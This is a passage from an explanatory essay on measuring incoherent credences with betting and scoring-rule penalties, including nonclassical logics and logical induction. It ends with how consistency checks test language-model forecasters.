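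The proof assumes that changing a credence doesn't change the facts, which is false for some self-referential claims. One example is "my credence in this claim is below 0.5". A credence of 0.5 makes this claim false, so credences of 0.5 in the claim and 1 in its negation receive a penalty of 0.25, while every coherent pair receives a penalty of at least 0.5.

### Other strictly proper rules

The proof has the same structure for other strictly proper rules, but what counts as "nearest" depends on the rule. If your credence in a claim is y and you announce x instead, your expected score goes up, and we use the size of the increase as the distance from y to x. Under the Brier score, the increase is (y − x)². In general it is called a Bregman divergence, and it can change if x and y are swapped.

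Predd and colleagues first show that the score of p in a world is the total divergence between p and that world, plus a term that does not depend on p. Each incoherent p then has exactly one coherent q for which the divergence from q to p is smallest. Replacing p with q lowers the score in every world by at least that divergence. The averaging argument still applies, so this divergence is again the largest improvement that any replacement for p can guarantee.

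The theorem covers scoring rules with no upper limit on the penalty, such as the logarithmic score. It also allows a different rule for each claim, so an evaluator can weight errors about some claims more heavily than errors about others.

Predd and colleagues assume that the score for a set of credences is the sum of the scores for its members. Later work, including Pruss's *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021), extends the theorem by dropping this assumption. According to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the first announced proof of the stronger result had flaws, but correct proofs followed. These proofs still require the scoring rule to be continuous, so that a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump.

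### The logarithmic version

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures incoherence with the logarithmic score and presents the result as an arbitrage profit. The forecaster's credences are the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that lets anyone change its price for a claim. A person who moves the price from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false, so she makes money by moving the price towards the truth and loses it by moving the price away.

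Each of these payments equals the difference between the logarithmic scores of the old and new prices. A trader who is sure of a profit has therefore found credences more accurate than the forecaster's in every world. The penalty is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

For a claim and its negation, a formula gives this profit directly. Let a be the forecaster's credence in the claim and b the credence in its negation. The trader has no reason to choose incoherent new prices, since by the theorem some coherent pair would earn her more in both worlds. So let her move the prices to x and 1 − x. Her profit is

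- 2 ln x − ln[a(1 − b)] if the claim is true
- 2 ln(1 − x) − ln[(1 − a)b] if it is false.

Raising x increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal. This happens when the ratio of x to 1 − x equals the ratio of √(a(1 − b)) to √((1 − a)b). Substituting that value of x gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

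In the free will example, the two square roots are about 0.592 and 0.387. They add up to 0.979, so the profit is about 0.043. The trader moves the prices to about 0.604 and 0.396, which differ slightly from the nearest pair under the Brier score.

The betting, Brier and logarithmic penalties don't always agree about which pair of credences is worse:

| Credences in a claim and its negation | Guaranteed profit per unit of total stake | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
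|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.057 |

Under the first two penalties, the free will credences are the worst and the other pairs are equally bad. Under the logarithmic penalty, the pair 0.89 and 0.01 is the worst. Its best repair raises the 0.01 to about 0.034, more than tripling it, and the logarithmic score is sensitive to such ratios. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* counts this as an advantage, because treating the last two pairs alike seems wrong in many applications. A forecaster who gives a rare disaster a 1% chance when she should say 3% may be making a serious mistake.

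The Brier and logarithmic penalties both shrink faster than the discrepancy does. Reducing the discrepancy tenfold, from credences of 0.5 and 0.6 to credences of 0.5 and 0.51, reduces the logarithmic penalty about a hundredfold, from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. This is useful with language models, whose answers to the same question vary a little from one run to the next. The paper counts a set of answers as failing a check only if the penalty reaches 0.01.

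The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who is certain of both a claim and its negation. Errors in recorded answers can't distort the penalty, because it doesn't use them. But one careless 0 or 1 from the forecaster can still outweigh every other penalty in an average.

### Partial improvements

A forecaster can guarantee a better score by moving only part of the way to coherence. If she moves a fraction t of the way from p to the nearest coherent credences q, her Brier score falls in every world by at least t(2 − t) times the squared distance between p and q. Going halfway therefore secures three quarters of the full guaranteed improvement. If her credences in A and not-A are 0.7 and 0.5, the halfway point is 0.65 and 0.45, which scores 0.325 if A is true and 0.725 if it is false. Both scores are 0.015 lower than before, and the guaranteed profit against her falls from 0.1 to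 0.05.

*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, given suitable measures of both. As Konek explains, Staffel uses results like this to say why being less incoherent is better. For any incoherent credences, some small shift towards coherence is sure to make them more accurate and to reduce the loss a bettor can guarantee. Konek thinks this strategy needs a small change because credences also have to guide action. He has shown that a smaller guaranteed loss can accompany worse decisions.

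A lower penalty does not prove greater accuracy, even for one person who changes one number. If the forecaster lowers 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves the 0.5 alone, the guaranteed profit against her also falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but her Brier score if A is true worsens from 0.34 to 0.41.

Dominance proves even less about which of two people is more accurate. For example, one person might have credences of 0.95 in a claim and 0.15 in its negation, while another has 0.5 in each. The first person is incoherent and gets a penalty of 0.005. But if the claim is true, the first person's accuracy score is 0.025 and the coherent person's is 0.5, where lower is better. Dominance compares incoherent credences only with particular improvements on them, and 0.5 and 0.5 is not one of the improvements on 0.95 and 0.15.

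### Does the choice of scoring rule beg the question?

Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich have defended absolute error, the distance between credence and truth value, as the right measure of inaccuracy. Joyce reports that Maher considers it natural and points out that teachers in effect use it when they average students' marks.

If absolute error is the right measure, the penalty in the free will example disappears. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false, and so do 0.6 and 0.4. No other pair has a lower total error in both cases, because the total depends only on the difference between the two credences, and increasing that difference reduces the error in one case by exactly as much as it raises it in the other.

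If exactly one of three claims is true, credences of one third in each have a total error of 4/3, whichever one it is, while credences of 0 in all three have a total error of 1. This measure therefore favors certainty that all three claims are false, although one of them must be true. Joyce makes the same point with a fair die, where six credences of 0 have a lower total error than six credences of 1/6.

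Joyce also disputes how natural absolute error is. Archery targets have circular rings because a miss of a given length counts the same in every direction, and circles correspond to squared distance. Under absolute error, the rings would be diamonds. But this example shows only that squared distance is natural in some settings, as absolute error is in others. The die example is a better argument, because nobody could sensibly grade forecasters by a rule that rewards them for denying every possible outcome.

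Joyce's 1998 argument relied on a list of conditions for measures of inaccuracy. Maher and Gibbard objected to one of them, a strong symmetry condition, and in 2009 Joyce agreed that it would be best to do without it. He treated another, convexity, as optional. Convexity implies that randomly nudging a credence up or down, with equal chances, makes it less accurate on average. The Brier score satisfies this condition. Absolute error violates it, but so does the spherical score, which is strictly proper.

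A more general objection is that the theorem depends almost entirely on the scoring rule and very little on the idea of accuracy. The idea of closeness to the truth doesn't favor the exponent 2 in the Brier score, yet the theorem fails if we replace it with another number, even 1.99 or 2.01. With cubed errors, for example, credences of 0.414 in each of three exclusive and exhaustive claims get a penalty of about 0.343 in every world, while credences of one third get 0.370, so an incoherent set dominates a coherent one. With an exponent of 1.99, credences of about 0.332 in each claim dominate credences of one third.

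These facts are correct, but they have a common explanation. Joyce points out that a rule that raises errors to a fixed power is strictly proper only when the exponent is 2. With cubed errors, someone whose credence is 0.8 gets the best expected score by announcing about 0.67, and with an exponent of 1.5, by announcing about 0.94. Strictly proper rules are not rare. They include the logarithmic and spherical scores, which are quite different from the Brier score, and the theorem holds for both.

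The dominance argument therefore depends on the case for strict propriety, which rests only on what a rule implies for people with coherent credences. An opponent can ask why incoherent credences don't deserve the same protection. In his 1998 paper, Joyce himself warned against arguing from expected accuracy, because expectations make proper sense only for people who are already coherent.

He later answers that the argument starts from a weak assumption, that coherent credences are permissible, and concludes that incoherent ones are not. Objective chances obey the laws of probability, so evidence about them could make any coherent set the right one to have but could never support an incoherent set. He also thinks one can argue from a weaker requirement than strict propriety, namely that no rule should let anything dominate a coherent set. Someone who sees no reason to match credences to known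 chances may still find these premises too close to the conclusion.

The dispute matters less to an evaluator than to a philosopher who wants to derive coherence from accuracy alone. Anyone who grades forecasts on resolved questions by the Brier score has already accepted a strictly proper rule. If unresolved questions also have true answers, the theorem applies to them under the same rule. It would be odd to ignore a guaranteed improvement in the score just because the answers are unavailable.

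### Rules that disagree about the repair

A set of credences can be dominated under each of two strictly proper rules even though no single alternative dominates it under both. In Pettigrew's example, Phil has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. The spherical score for one claim is 1 − c/√(c² + (1 − c)²), where c is the credence in the claim if it is true and one minus that credence if it is false. Under this score, the coherent pairs that dominate Phil's have a credence in the claim between about 0.839 and 0.848. Under the logarithmic score, the range is about 0.849 to 0.859. No pair, coherent or not, dominates Phil's credences under both scores.

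Pettigrew, developing an objection by Aaron Bronfman, argues that this defeats the argument unless we can settle on one measure. If one measure is correct but Phil doesn't know which, no alternative is sure to be more accurate, given everything he is unsure about. If accuracy is too vague to pick out one measure, no alternative is definitely more accurate in every world. The argument works if Phil may choose a measure for himself, but Pettigrew sees no reason why Phil must choose just one. Pettigrew avoids the problem by adding a symmetry requirement that leaves only the Brier score.

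According to Pettigrew, Joyce considers this unnecessary. He thinks the objection assumes that an argument for coherence must tell Phil which credences to adopt, when it need only show that his present ones are irrational. An evaluator can avoid the problem more simply by announcing the scoring rule in advance. The size of the penalty and the repair it favours will then depend on the rule chosen.

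### When the evidence supports one of the credences

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised the worry that all the dominating credences might conflict with a person's evidence. Suppose a person knows that a biased coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.5 in tails. Only her credence in tails is wrong, but every pair of credences that dominates hers also changes her credence in heads. If she changes only her credence in tails, she gets closer to the truth if the coin lands one way and further from it if the coin lands the other way. Correcting that credence to 0.3 raises her Brier score from 0.74 to 0.98 if the coin lands tails.

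Joyce's principle, as Pettigrew states it, is that every consistent body of evidence supports dominating credences better than the credences they dominate. He denies that she has to adopt one of the dominating credences, so others may be better supported still. For example, at the coin's true chances, her credences have an expected Brier score of 0.46. The dominating pair, 0.6 and 0.4, has an expected score of 0.44, and the pair 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest, 0.42.

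This reply works if evidence merely makes some credences better than others. It is less convincing if knowing the chance rules out every credence in heads except 0.7, because every pair that dominates hers is then ruled out too. Pettigrew had endorsed a principle that rules out an option only if it is dominated by another option that is not itself irrational. He also holds that credences should match known chances. R. A. Briggs objected that, together with this view, the principle is too weak to show that all incoherent credences are irrational. Pettigrew agrees that his original formulation was mistaken.

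A penalty can show that a set of credences is incoherent, but not which credence is wrong. Weighting the claims helps only a little. If errors about heads count three times as much as errors about tails, the nearest coherent pair becomes 0.65 and 0.35, but no finite weights make it exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Choosing the right repair requires knowing which of the two credences the evidence supports.

When two credences are incoherent, changing the wrong one can be worse than leaving both alone. Pettigrew and Briggs, following Susan Vineberg, note that someone who can't help having an unreasonable attitude may have to choose between being consistent and being reasonable elsewhere. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, and a person is stuck with a credence of 0.9 in heads but has the correct credence of 0.7 in tails. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.1 would make her coherent, but it would raise her expected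 Brier score, at the coin's true chances, from 0.78 to 1.14.

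## What coherence requires when the truth is disputed, necessary or never found out

Both penalties measure what someone can guarantee across a list of worlds, so calculating either one requires that list. Nobody disputes the two entries on the list for whether it will rain tomorrow. The list for free will is disputed, because people disagree about whether anyone will ever find the answer, whether there is one, whether it could have been different, and what else follows from it.

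Each of these disagreements affects the penalty in a predictable direction. Adding a world to the list never raises a penalty and often lowers it, because the bettor then has to profit in one more case. Removing a world has the opposite effect.

### Bets that nobody settles

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that humans have free will and 0.5 that they don't. A bettor sells her a $1 bet on each claim, for $0.70 and $0.50, or $1.20 in total. If nobody ever finds out which claim is true, whether he keeps the money depends on what they agreed about unsettled bets.

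They might have agreed to return the stakes if the question is never answered. He would then hand back the $1.20 and make nothing. Under this rule, any set of bets earns zero if no answer comes, so when a question may go unanswered, the guaranteed profit is zero whatever her credences are. An evaluator could count only what the bettor is sure to make if an answer comes, which is still 20 cents. But under this rule her prices no longer measure her credence in a claim, only her credence in it on the supposition that somebody settles it. Take the claim that there is life elsewhere in the galaxy. A search might find some, but it could hardly establish that there is none, so the stakes go back unless the claim is true. A fair price for the bet is therefore close to $1, even for someone who thinks life elsewhere very unlikely.

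Under a second rule, a bet pays only if somebody establishes the claim, and otherwise the buyer loses what she paid. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2001) develops this rule from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that people who bet on a claim care less about whether it is true than about whether anyone will discover that it is. Weatherson's example is a bet on whether the defendant in a famous murder case was guilty. The winner gets $1 plus interest from the day of the bet, so a long wait costs her nothing. Even so, it might be sensible to quote less than 50 cents for a bet on guilt and the same for a bet on innocence, since both may turn out worthless.

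Under this rule, credences in a claim and its negation may total less than 1. If an agent quotes 40 cents and 30 cents, a bettor who buys both bets pays 70 cents and loses all of it if the question stays open, so the classical penalty of 0.15 per unit of stake falls to zero. An agent whose credences total more than 1 is still open to a Dutch book. The seller of the two free will bets owes at most $1 and may owe nothing, so he keeps at least 20 cents and the penalty remains 0.1.

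Harman thought the usual Dutch book argument would beg the question against someone who quotes 40 and 30 cents for the two bets, because it assumes that one of them will pay.

The third rule assumes an ideal judge who knows whether the claim is true and pays accordingly, even if no human ever learns the answer. Exactly one bet now pays, so the classical requirement applies again, and an agent who quotes 40 and 30 cents loses 30 cents either way. No such judge exists, but this matters little to anyone who already reads the bets as a test of whether the agent values the same thing consistently. The rule does, however, require that there be a fact about whether the claim is true.

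An evaluator should therefore make clear which question a language model is answering. A model that gives 0.4 to "someone will show that A" and 0.3 to "someone will show that not-A" has made no mistake, because the remaining 0.3 covers the possibility that nobody shows either. The same numbers for "A is true" and "A is false" are incoherent under the judge's rule.

The accuracy argument doesn't require choosing a payment rule, and its proof doesn't depend on which world is actual. Credences of 0.4 and 0.3 in a claim and its negation have a Brier score 0.045 worse than credences of 0.55 and 0.45, whether the claim is true or false. This holds for an event whose last witness died centuries ago as well as for tomorrow's weather, so lost evidence doesn't weaken the accuracy penalty. A claim that is neither true nor false is a more serious problem, because the argument needs the claim to have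 a truth value, even if nobody discovers it.

### Claims with no determinate truth value

Some philosophers hold that "A or not-A" can fail. The best-known alternative to classical logic is intuitionistic logic, which was developed for mathematics and ties the truth of a statement to the possibility of proving it. In this logic, someone with no proof of either A or its negation has no ground for asserting "A or not-A".

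Weatherson keeps the three laws of probability, states separately that no claim is more probable than what it entails, and changes the logic these laws use. Credences in A and not-A must total 1 only if "A or not-A" is a logical truth. In intuitionistic logic it need not be, so the total, which equals the credence in "A or not-A", can be anything from 0 to 1.

This gives a way to represent complete ignorance. The statistician Glenn Shafer had argued that someone with no evidence about A should have a credence of 0 in both A and not-A. He kept full confidence in "A or not-A", so he had to give up the rule that credences in incompatible claims add up. Weatherson thinks this is the wrong thing to give up. An intuitionist doesn't have to be fully confident in "A or not-A", so they can have a credence of 0 in both A and not-A and keep the rule.

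A Dutch book argument supports these laws too. It treats inquiry as a branching tree of stages, where a claim known at one stage stays known at every later stage on that branch. A bet on a claim pays at a stage where the claim is known, and a bet on "A or B" pays only if a bet on A or a bet on B does. The agent cannot count on ever reaching a later stage. She is incoherent if she values one collection of bets above another that is sure to pay at least as much. For example, a bet on A plus a bet on B always pays the same total as a bet on "A or B" plus a bet on "A and B", so she should value the two pairs equally. Weatherson proves that an agent avoids all such mistakes exactly when her credences obey the intuitionistic laws. He admits that it is unrealistic to value a collection of bets by adding up the values of its parts, and critics of the classical argument reject the same step.

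*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) gives a more general treatment that covers several rival logics. One example is a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Many people think there is no fact about whether it is red. To decide what credences are reasonable, Williams asks what credence someone who knew everything about the swatch would have in "it is red". The answer is 1 for an ordinary truth and 0 for an ordinary falsehood, but philosophers disagree about borderline cases. The right credence may be 0 if the claim is neither true nor false, 1 if it is both true and false (as some say of the sentence "this sentence is not true"), and 0.5 if it is half true.

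A world then assigns one of these numbers to every claim, and coherent credences are weighted averages of the worlds, as before. The permitted totals follow by arithmetic:

| View of the middle case | A and not-A in the middle case | Permitted total for A and not-A | Credence in "A or not-A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: there is none | – | Exactly 1 | 1 |
| Intuitionistic: neither is established | 0 and 0 | 0 to 1 | Same as the total |
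| Gap: neither true nor false | 0 and 0 | 0 to 1 | Same as the total |
| Supervaluation: depends how one sharpens a vague word | 0 and 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Glut: both true and false | 1 and 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Half true | 0.5 and 0.5 | Exactly 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The supervaluation view counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Wherever we draw the line for red, a borderline swatch falls on one side of it, so "it is red or it is not red" is true, although neither "it is red" nor "it is not red" is true. On this view, a credence in "A or not-A" can exceed the sum of the credences in A and in not-A.

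Both penalties carry over to all of these views. Williams credits Jeff Paris with proving that a set of credences is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is not a weighted average of the permitted truth values. Williams's *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* extends Joyce's dominance argument in the same way. These extensions work because the proofs for the betting and Brier penalties rely on the nearest point in a solid shape whose corners are the worlds, and don't require the corners' coordinates to be only 0s and 1s. Molinari's *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (2023) extends a different accuracy argument, by the statistician Dennis Lindley, to several logics in which every truth value is 0 or 1.

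The method needs a number for the middle case, and some philosophers don't supply one. Williams mentions Tim Maudlin, who accepts a middle status for paradoxical sentences but denies that it gives any guidance about what to believe. Anyone computing a penalty on Maudlin's view would have to add that number.

The free will credences of 0.7 and 0.5 are incoherent on every row of the table except the one for gluts, where they are coherent if the agent also has a credence of 0.2 in "humans do and do not have free will". Few people who give 0.7 and 0.5 would also give 0.2 to that contradiction, so asking them about it would usually reveal the incoherence.

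An evaluator has to take some position on logic to test anything about negation. To be fair to every view, it might list all the worlds that any view allows and penalize only the credences that every view rules out. But if gaps and gluts are both allowed, the worlds for A and not-A include (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These are the corners of the unit square, so every pair of credences is coherent and none can fail the check on negation.

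### Necessary truths

Classical logic doesn't settle the list either. On a common view, if utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics, it would have been right however history had gone. Many other philosophical theses are also necessarily true if true and necessarily false if false.

*Dutch Book Arguments* notes that some versions of the probability axioms require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, while others require it about all logical truths or even all necessary truths. On the last version, the list of worlds includes only genuinely possible ones. Utilitarianism then has the same truth value in every listed world, so the only coherent credence in it is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

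This is useless to an evaluator. If someone has credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in its negation, a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from her of 0.4 per unit if utilitarianism is true and 0.6 if it is false. The evaluator would have to know whether utilitarianism is true before calculating her penalty.

The same problem arises in mathematics. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory of probability in full, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz warns that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we can't simply observe that people lack credence 1 in necessary truths. We observe them saying they don't know a digit of π, or miscounting their change. This warning has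 less force for a penalty on stated numbers, because a forecaster can state a probability of 0.1 for a digit.

Hacking's solution is to enlarge the list of worlds to include every personally possible one. A world is personally possible for someone at a given time if she hasn't yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) defends this choice by asking in which worlds an option must be worse than some alternative for it to be irrational to choose it. Counting only the actual world would make every unlucky choice irrational. Counting only genuinely possible worlds is also too harsh. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so no genuinely possible world contains one without the other, but someone who has never heard this can't be blamed for failing to rule such worlds out. If there is an alternative that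 is better in every world she hasn't ruled out, however, she is in a position to see that her choice is a bad one.

A variation on Pettigrew's example shows the effect on a penalty. Someone has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.4 in C, where C is in fact the claim "A or B".

- At first she doesn't know how C is related to the others. All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible, so any credences are coherent and her penalty is 0.
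- She then learns that C means "A or B". Four worlds remain, and C must be at least as probable as A. The guaranteed profit rises to 0.05 per unit of total stake.
- Finally she learns that A and B exclude each other. Three worlds remain, and C must equal the sum of A and B. The guaranteed profit is now about 0.133.

Her credences never changed. She learned more logic, and the same numbers became harder to excuse.

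Sinan Dogramaci objects that this standard is empty, since any claim might be false in some world that somebody has failed to rule out. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no claim that everyone must be certain of, each person must still be certain of whatever she has personally established. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication, he would be irrational by his own standards.

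The reply works for Pettigrew, who can remember what he has proved. An evaluator has no comparable record of what a language model has ruled out, and a model may derive a result in one conversation and miss it in the next. The evaluator therefore has to choose the worlds by convention, and a reasonable one is to use only relations that a competent reader could see from the sentences themselves.

### Limiting the bettor

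One can restrict the bettor instead of adding worlds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who posts a price each day for every sentence in a mathematical language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. On a given day, the worlds are the assignments of truth values that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem published so far true. Many of these worlds contain contradictions that nobody has found yet.

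A trader is a program that reads the price history and buys and sells at the posted prices. It must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unbounded profits while risking only a bounded amount. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this condition as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books, and they prove that a computer program can satisfy it.

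If a program is too slow to run, the claims that it outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 still obviously exclude each other, long before anyone knows the output. A reasoner might price both claims at $1 until the output was known. If she did this for one program after another, a trader who spotted the pattern could sell her both claims every time and get rich. The intuitive case for the criterion in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a reasoner who misses an efficiently recognizable pattern will be exploited by a trader who finds it. Where no pattern helps, the reasoner may remain uncertain, and she ends up with a credence of about 10% that a given remote digit of π is a 7.

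Full coherence across all of arithmetic, by contrast, can't be computed. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider probability functions that give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Such a function would separate the truths of arithmetic from the falsehoods, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. So the function can't be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. When Mercier and colleagues base the laws of probability on what can be proved instead of what is true, the probabilities become definable, but no computer could produce them even with unlimited time. The result concerns all arithmetical sentences at once and doesn't prevent anyone from checking a handful. But it is a good reason not to treat every incoherence about mathematics as a failing that more effort could have removed.

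Logical induction remains a standard reference on uncertainty about unproved statements, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer for an agent that has to predict an unfamiliar program. But it doesn't provide an incoherence penalty for a test. Its guarantees concern the long run, and changing the prices that represent its credences on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. A model could therefore answer today's questions with any degree of incoherence and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Philosophy also lacks the steady supply of theorems that constrains the prices in their framework. An evaluator can still borrow the principle that a fault counts against a reasoner only if someone with limited resources could find it.

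### When the entailment is itself in dispute

In the cases so far, the evaluator knew how the claims were related, even when the person being tested did not. In philosophy, the evaluator may not know either. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and a credence of 0.9 that people are morally responsible for some of what they do.

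Incompatibilists hold that determinism rules out moral responsibility. If they are right, the two claims cannot both be true. A bettor sells the model a half-unit bet on each claim for a total of 0.85. At most one bet pays out, costing him 0.5, so his guaranteed profit is 0.35 per unit of total stake. This penalty is more than three times the one in the free will example. The nearest coherent credences are 0.45 and 0.55.

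Compatibilists hold that both claims can be true, so their list of worlds includes a fourth, in which the bettor has to pay out on both bets and loses 0.15. The penalty is zero because two unrelated claims can have any credences between 0 and 1, and so no set of bets guarantees a profit.

The number is therefore either 0.35 or 0, and choosing between them means taking a side in the old philosophical dispute over whether determinism rules out responsibility. A developer who trained a model on the first version of this check would be teaching it incompatibilism, and couldn't detect this from the linear program because the list of worlds is an input to it. Andrews avoids the problem for weather by building the events out of known worlds, but nobody can do that for determinism and responsibility.

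A better check asks for one more credence, in the claim that determinism excludes moral responsibility. At most two of the three claims can then be true, which compatibilists and incompatibilists can both accept, so the three credences may total no more than 2. The model has already stated 0.8 and 0.9, which leaves at most 0.3 for incompatibilism. If its credence there is 0.6, the bettor sells it all three bets for 2.3 and owes at most 2, a guaranteed profit of at least 0.3, or 0.1 per bet. The model can lower this penalty by revising any of the three credences, and the evaluator has not told it which one to revise.

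### Which relations are safer to test

The rules for conjunction are the safest to enforce. On every view in the table above, the credence in "A and B" can't be higher than the credence in either part, or lower than the sum of the two minus 1. The earlier credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B require at least 0.3 in "A and B", so a credence of 0.2 is incoherent whether or not one accepts gaps, gluts or half-truths. The rules also meet the standard for a limited reasoner, because the wording shows how "A and B" is related to its parts.

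Requiring credences in a claim and its negation to total 1 is nearly as safe, if the evaluator is careful about totals below 1. Only people who accept true contradictions would defend a total above 1, but someone who doubts that the claim has a truth value might defend a total below 1. Where that doubt is reasonable, the evaluator could penalize only totals above 1. A philosopher who thinks that all moral claims are false rejects both "lying is always wrong" and "lying is sometimes permissible", so the evaluator should instead negate the first claim with "it is not the case that lying is always wrong".

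Paraphrase is the least safe of the three checks, although it looks the most harmless. In forecasting, two wordings of a question about an election plainly describe the same event. But to use a paraphrase check in philosophy, the evaluator must assume that two sentences have the same truth value in every world, and philosophers spend much of their time arguing about such equivalences. Before 1963, many of them would have accepted "she has a justified true belief that it is noon" as another way of saying "she knows that it is noon". Edmund Gettier then described cases in which a belief is justified and true only by luck, and most philosophers concluded that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. A check built on that paraphrase in 1962 would have penalized anyone who had already seen the difference. Paraphrases in logic are disputed too, since intuitionists deny that "it is not the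 case that A is false" always implies A.

Andrews's advice to count disagreement between wordings as incoherence therefore works better for questions about weather than for questions about ethics. Changes of spelling or word order are harmless. For a larger rewording, the evaluator can ask the model how likely it is that the two sentences are either both true or both false. If the model's credences in the two sentences are 0.7 and 0.5, only an answer below 0.2 or above 0.8 is incoherent.

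## Consistency checks between a few related forecasts

A consistency check applies the theorems on a small scale to a forecaster, such as a language model. The tester writes a few logically related questions, measures how far the forecaster's answers break the relation, and decides how large a discrepancy counts as a failure. Most such tests use forecasts of public events, because people seldom dispute how one claim about such events bears on another.

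### The first tests

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the problem of judging a model that is better than any human at its task. If such a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, and anyone can check whether it does.

The three researchers tried such checks on chess, legal decisions and forecasting. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, but its evaluations were sometimes inconsistent. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who should win. Yet when the researchers did this to 200,000 positions, the engine's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

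In the forecasting test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered 380 questions in 1,220 variants, and the median of several answers to each served as the forecast. Each of the four consistency checks had its own measure of violation, from 0 to 1, and a violation above 0.2 counted as strong.

| Check | Measure of violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
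| Negation | Distance of the two credences' total from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest difference between answers to different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity: forecasts for five years of a quantity that can only rise, or only fall | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: the credence in A given B, times the credence in B, equals the credence in B given A, times the credence in A | Square root of the difference between the two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

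The measures share a scale, but a violation of 0.2 means something different for each check, so an average across checks would be hard to interpret. For negation, it means the credences add up to 1.2 or 0.8. The measure for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so a gap of only 0.04 between the products becomes a violation of 0.2, which is probably one reason GPT-4 still failed that check most of the time. The measure for monotonicity depends only on the order of the forecasts. If a model puts the 100-metre records for two neighbouring years in the wrong order, its violation is 0.05 whether it is out by a hundredth of a second or a whole second.

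Fluri and colleagues also told the models to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate on paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its performance on Bayes' rule did not change significantly. A fix for one check may do nothing for the others, so it helps to test many relations.

### From base questions to answers

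Paleka, Tramèr and five other researchers then presented *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their benchmark automates most of the work and measures every violation in the same units.

They began by collecting base questions from three sources. The forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold supplied 242 usable questions that resolved between May and August 2024. For the second set, language models turned news articles into yes-or-no questions. News articles mostly report things that happened, so most of the answers would have been "yes". GPT-4o therefore wrote variants with a different company, place or other detail, such as a question about a Ford software upgrade based on one about Tesla. This produced 2,621 questions with known answers, of which they used 1,000. For the third set, GPT-4o invented questions about events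 up to 2028, using example questions and topic tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA".

GPT-4o then used the base questions to write groups of two to four related questions, along with detailed rules for how each one resolves. Combining base questions at random would have produced many strange results, such as the paper's example of whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. So a model rated 2,000 combinations from 0 to 10 for how sensible it was to consider the questions together, and the team chose the top 200 for each relation.

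Another model call checked whether the questions in each group had the intended relation. Its instructions included an example pair of questions, whether at least half of the world's population would live in Asia in 2050 and whether Asia would have at least 3 billion residents that year. The checker should reject this pair because a yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world's population is large enough.

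Finally, the forecaster answers each question separately. The team tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, some both with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each of ten relations, 5,000 groups in all. Because of the cost, o1-preview answered only 50 groups per relation.

### The ten relations

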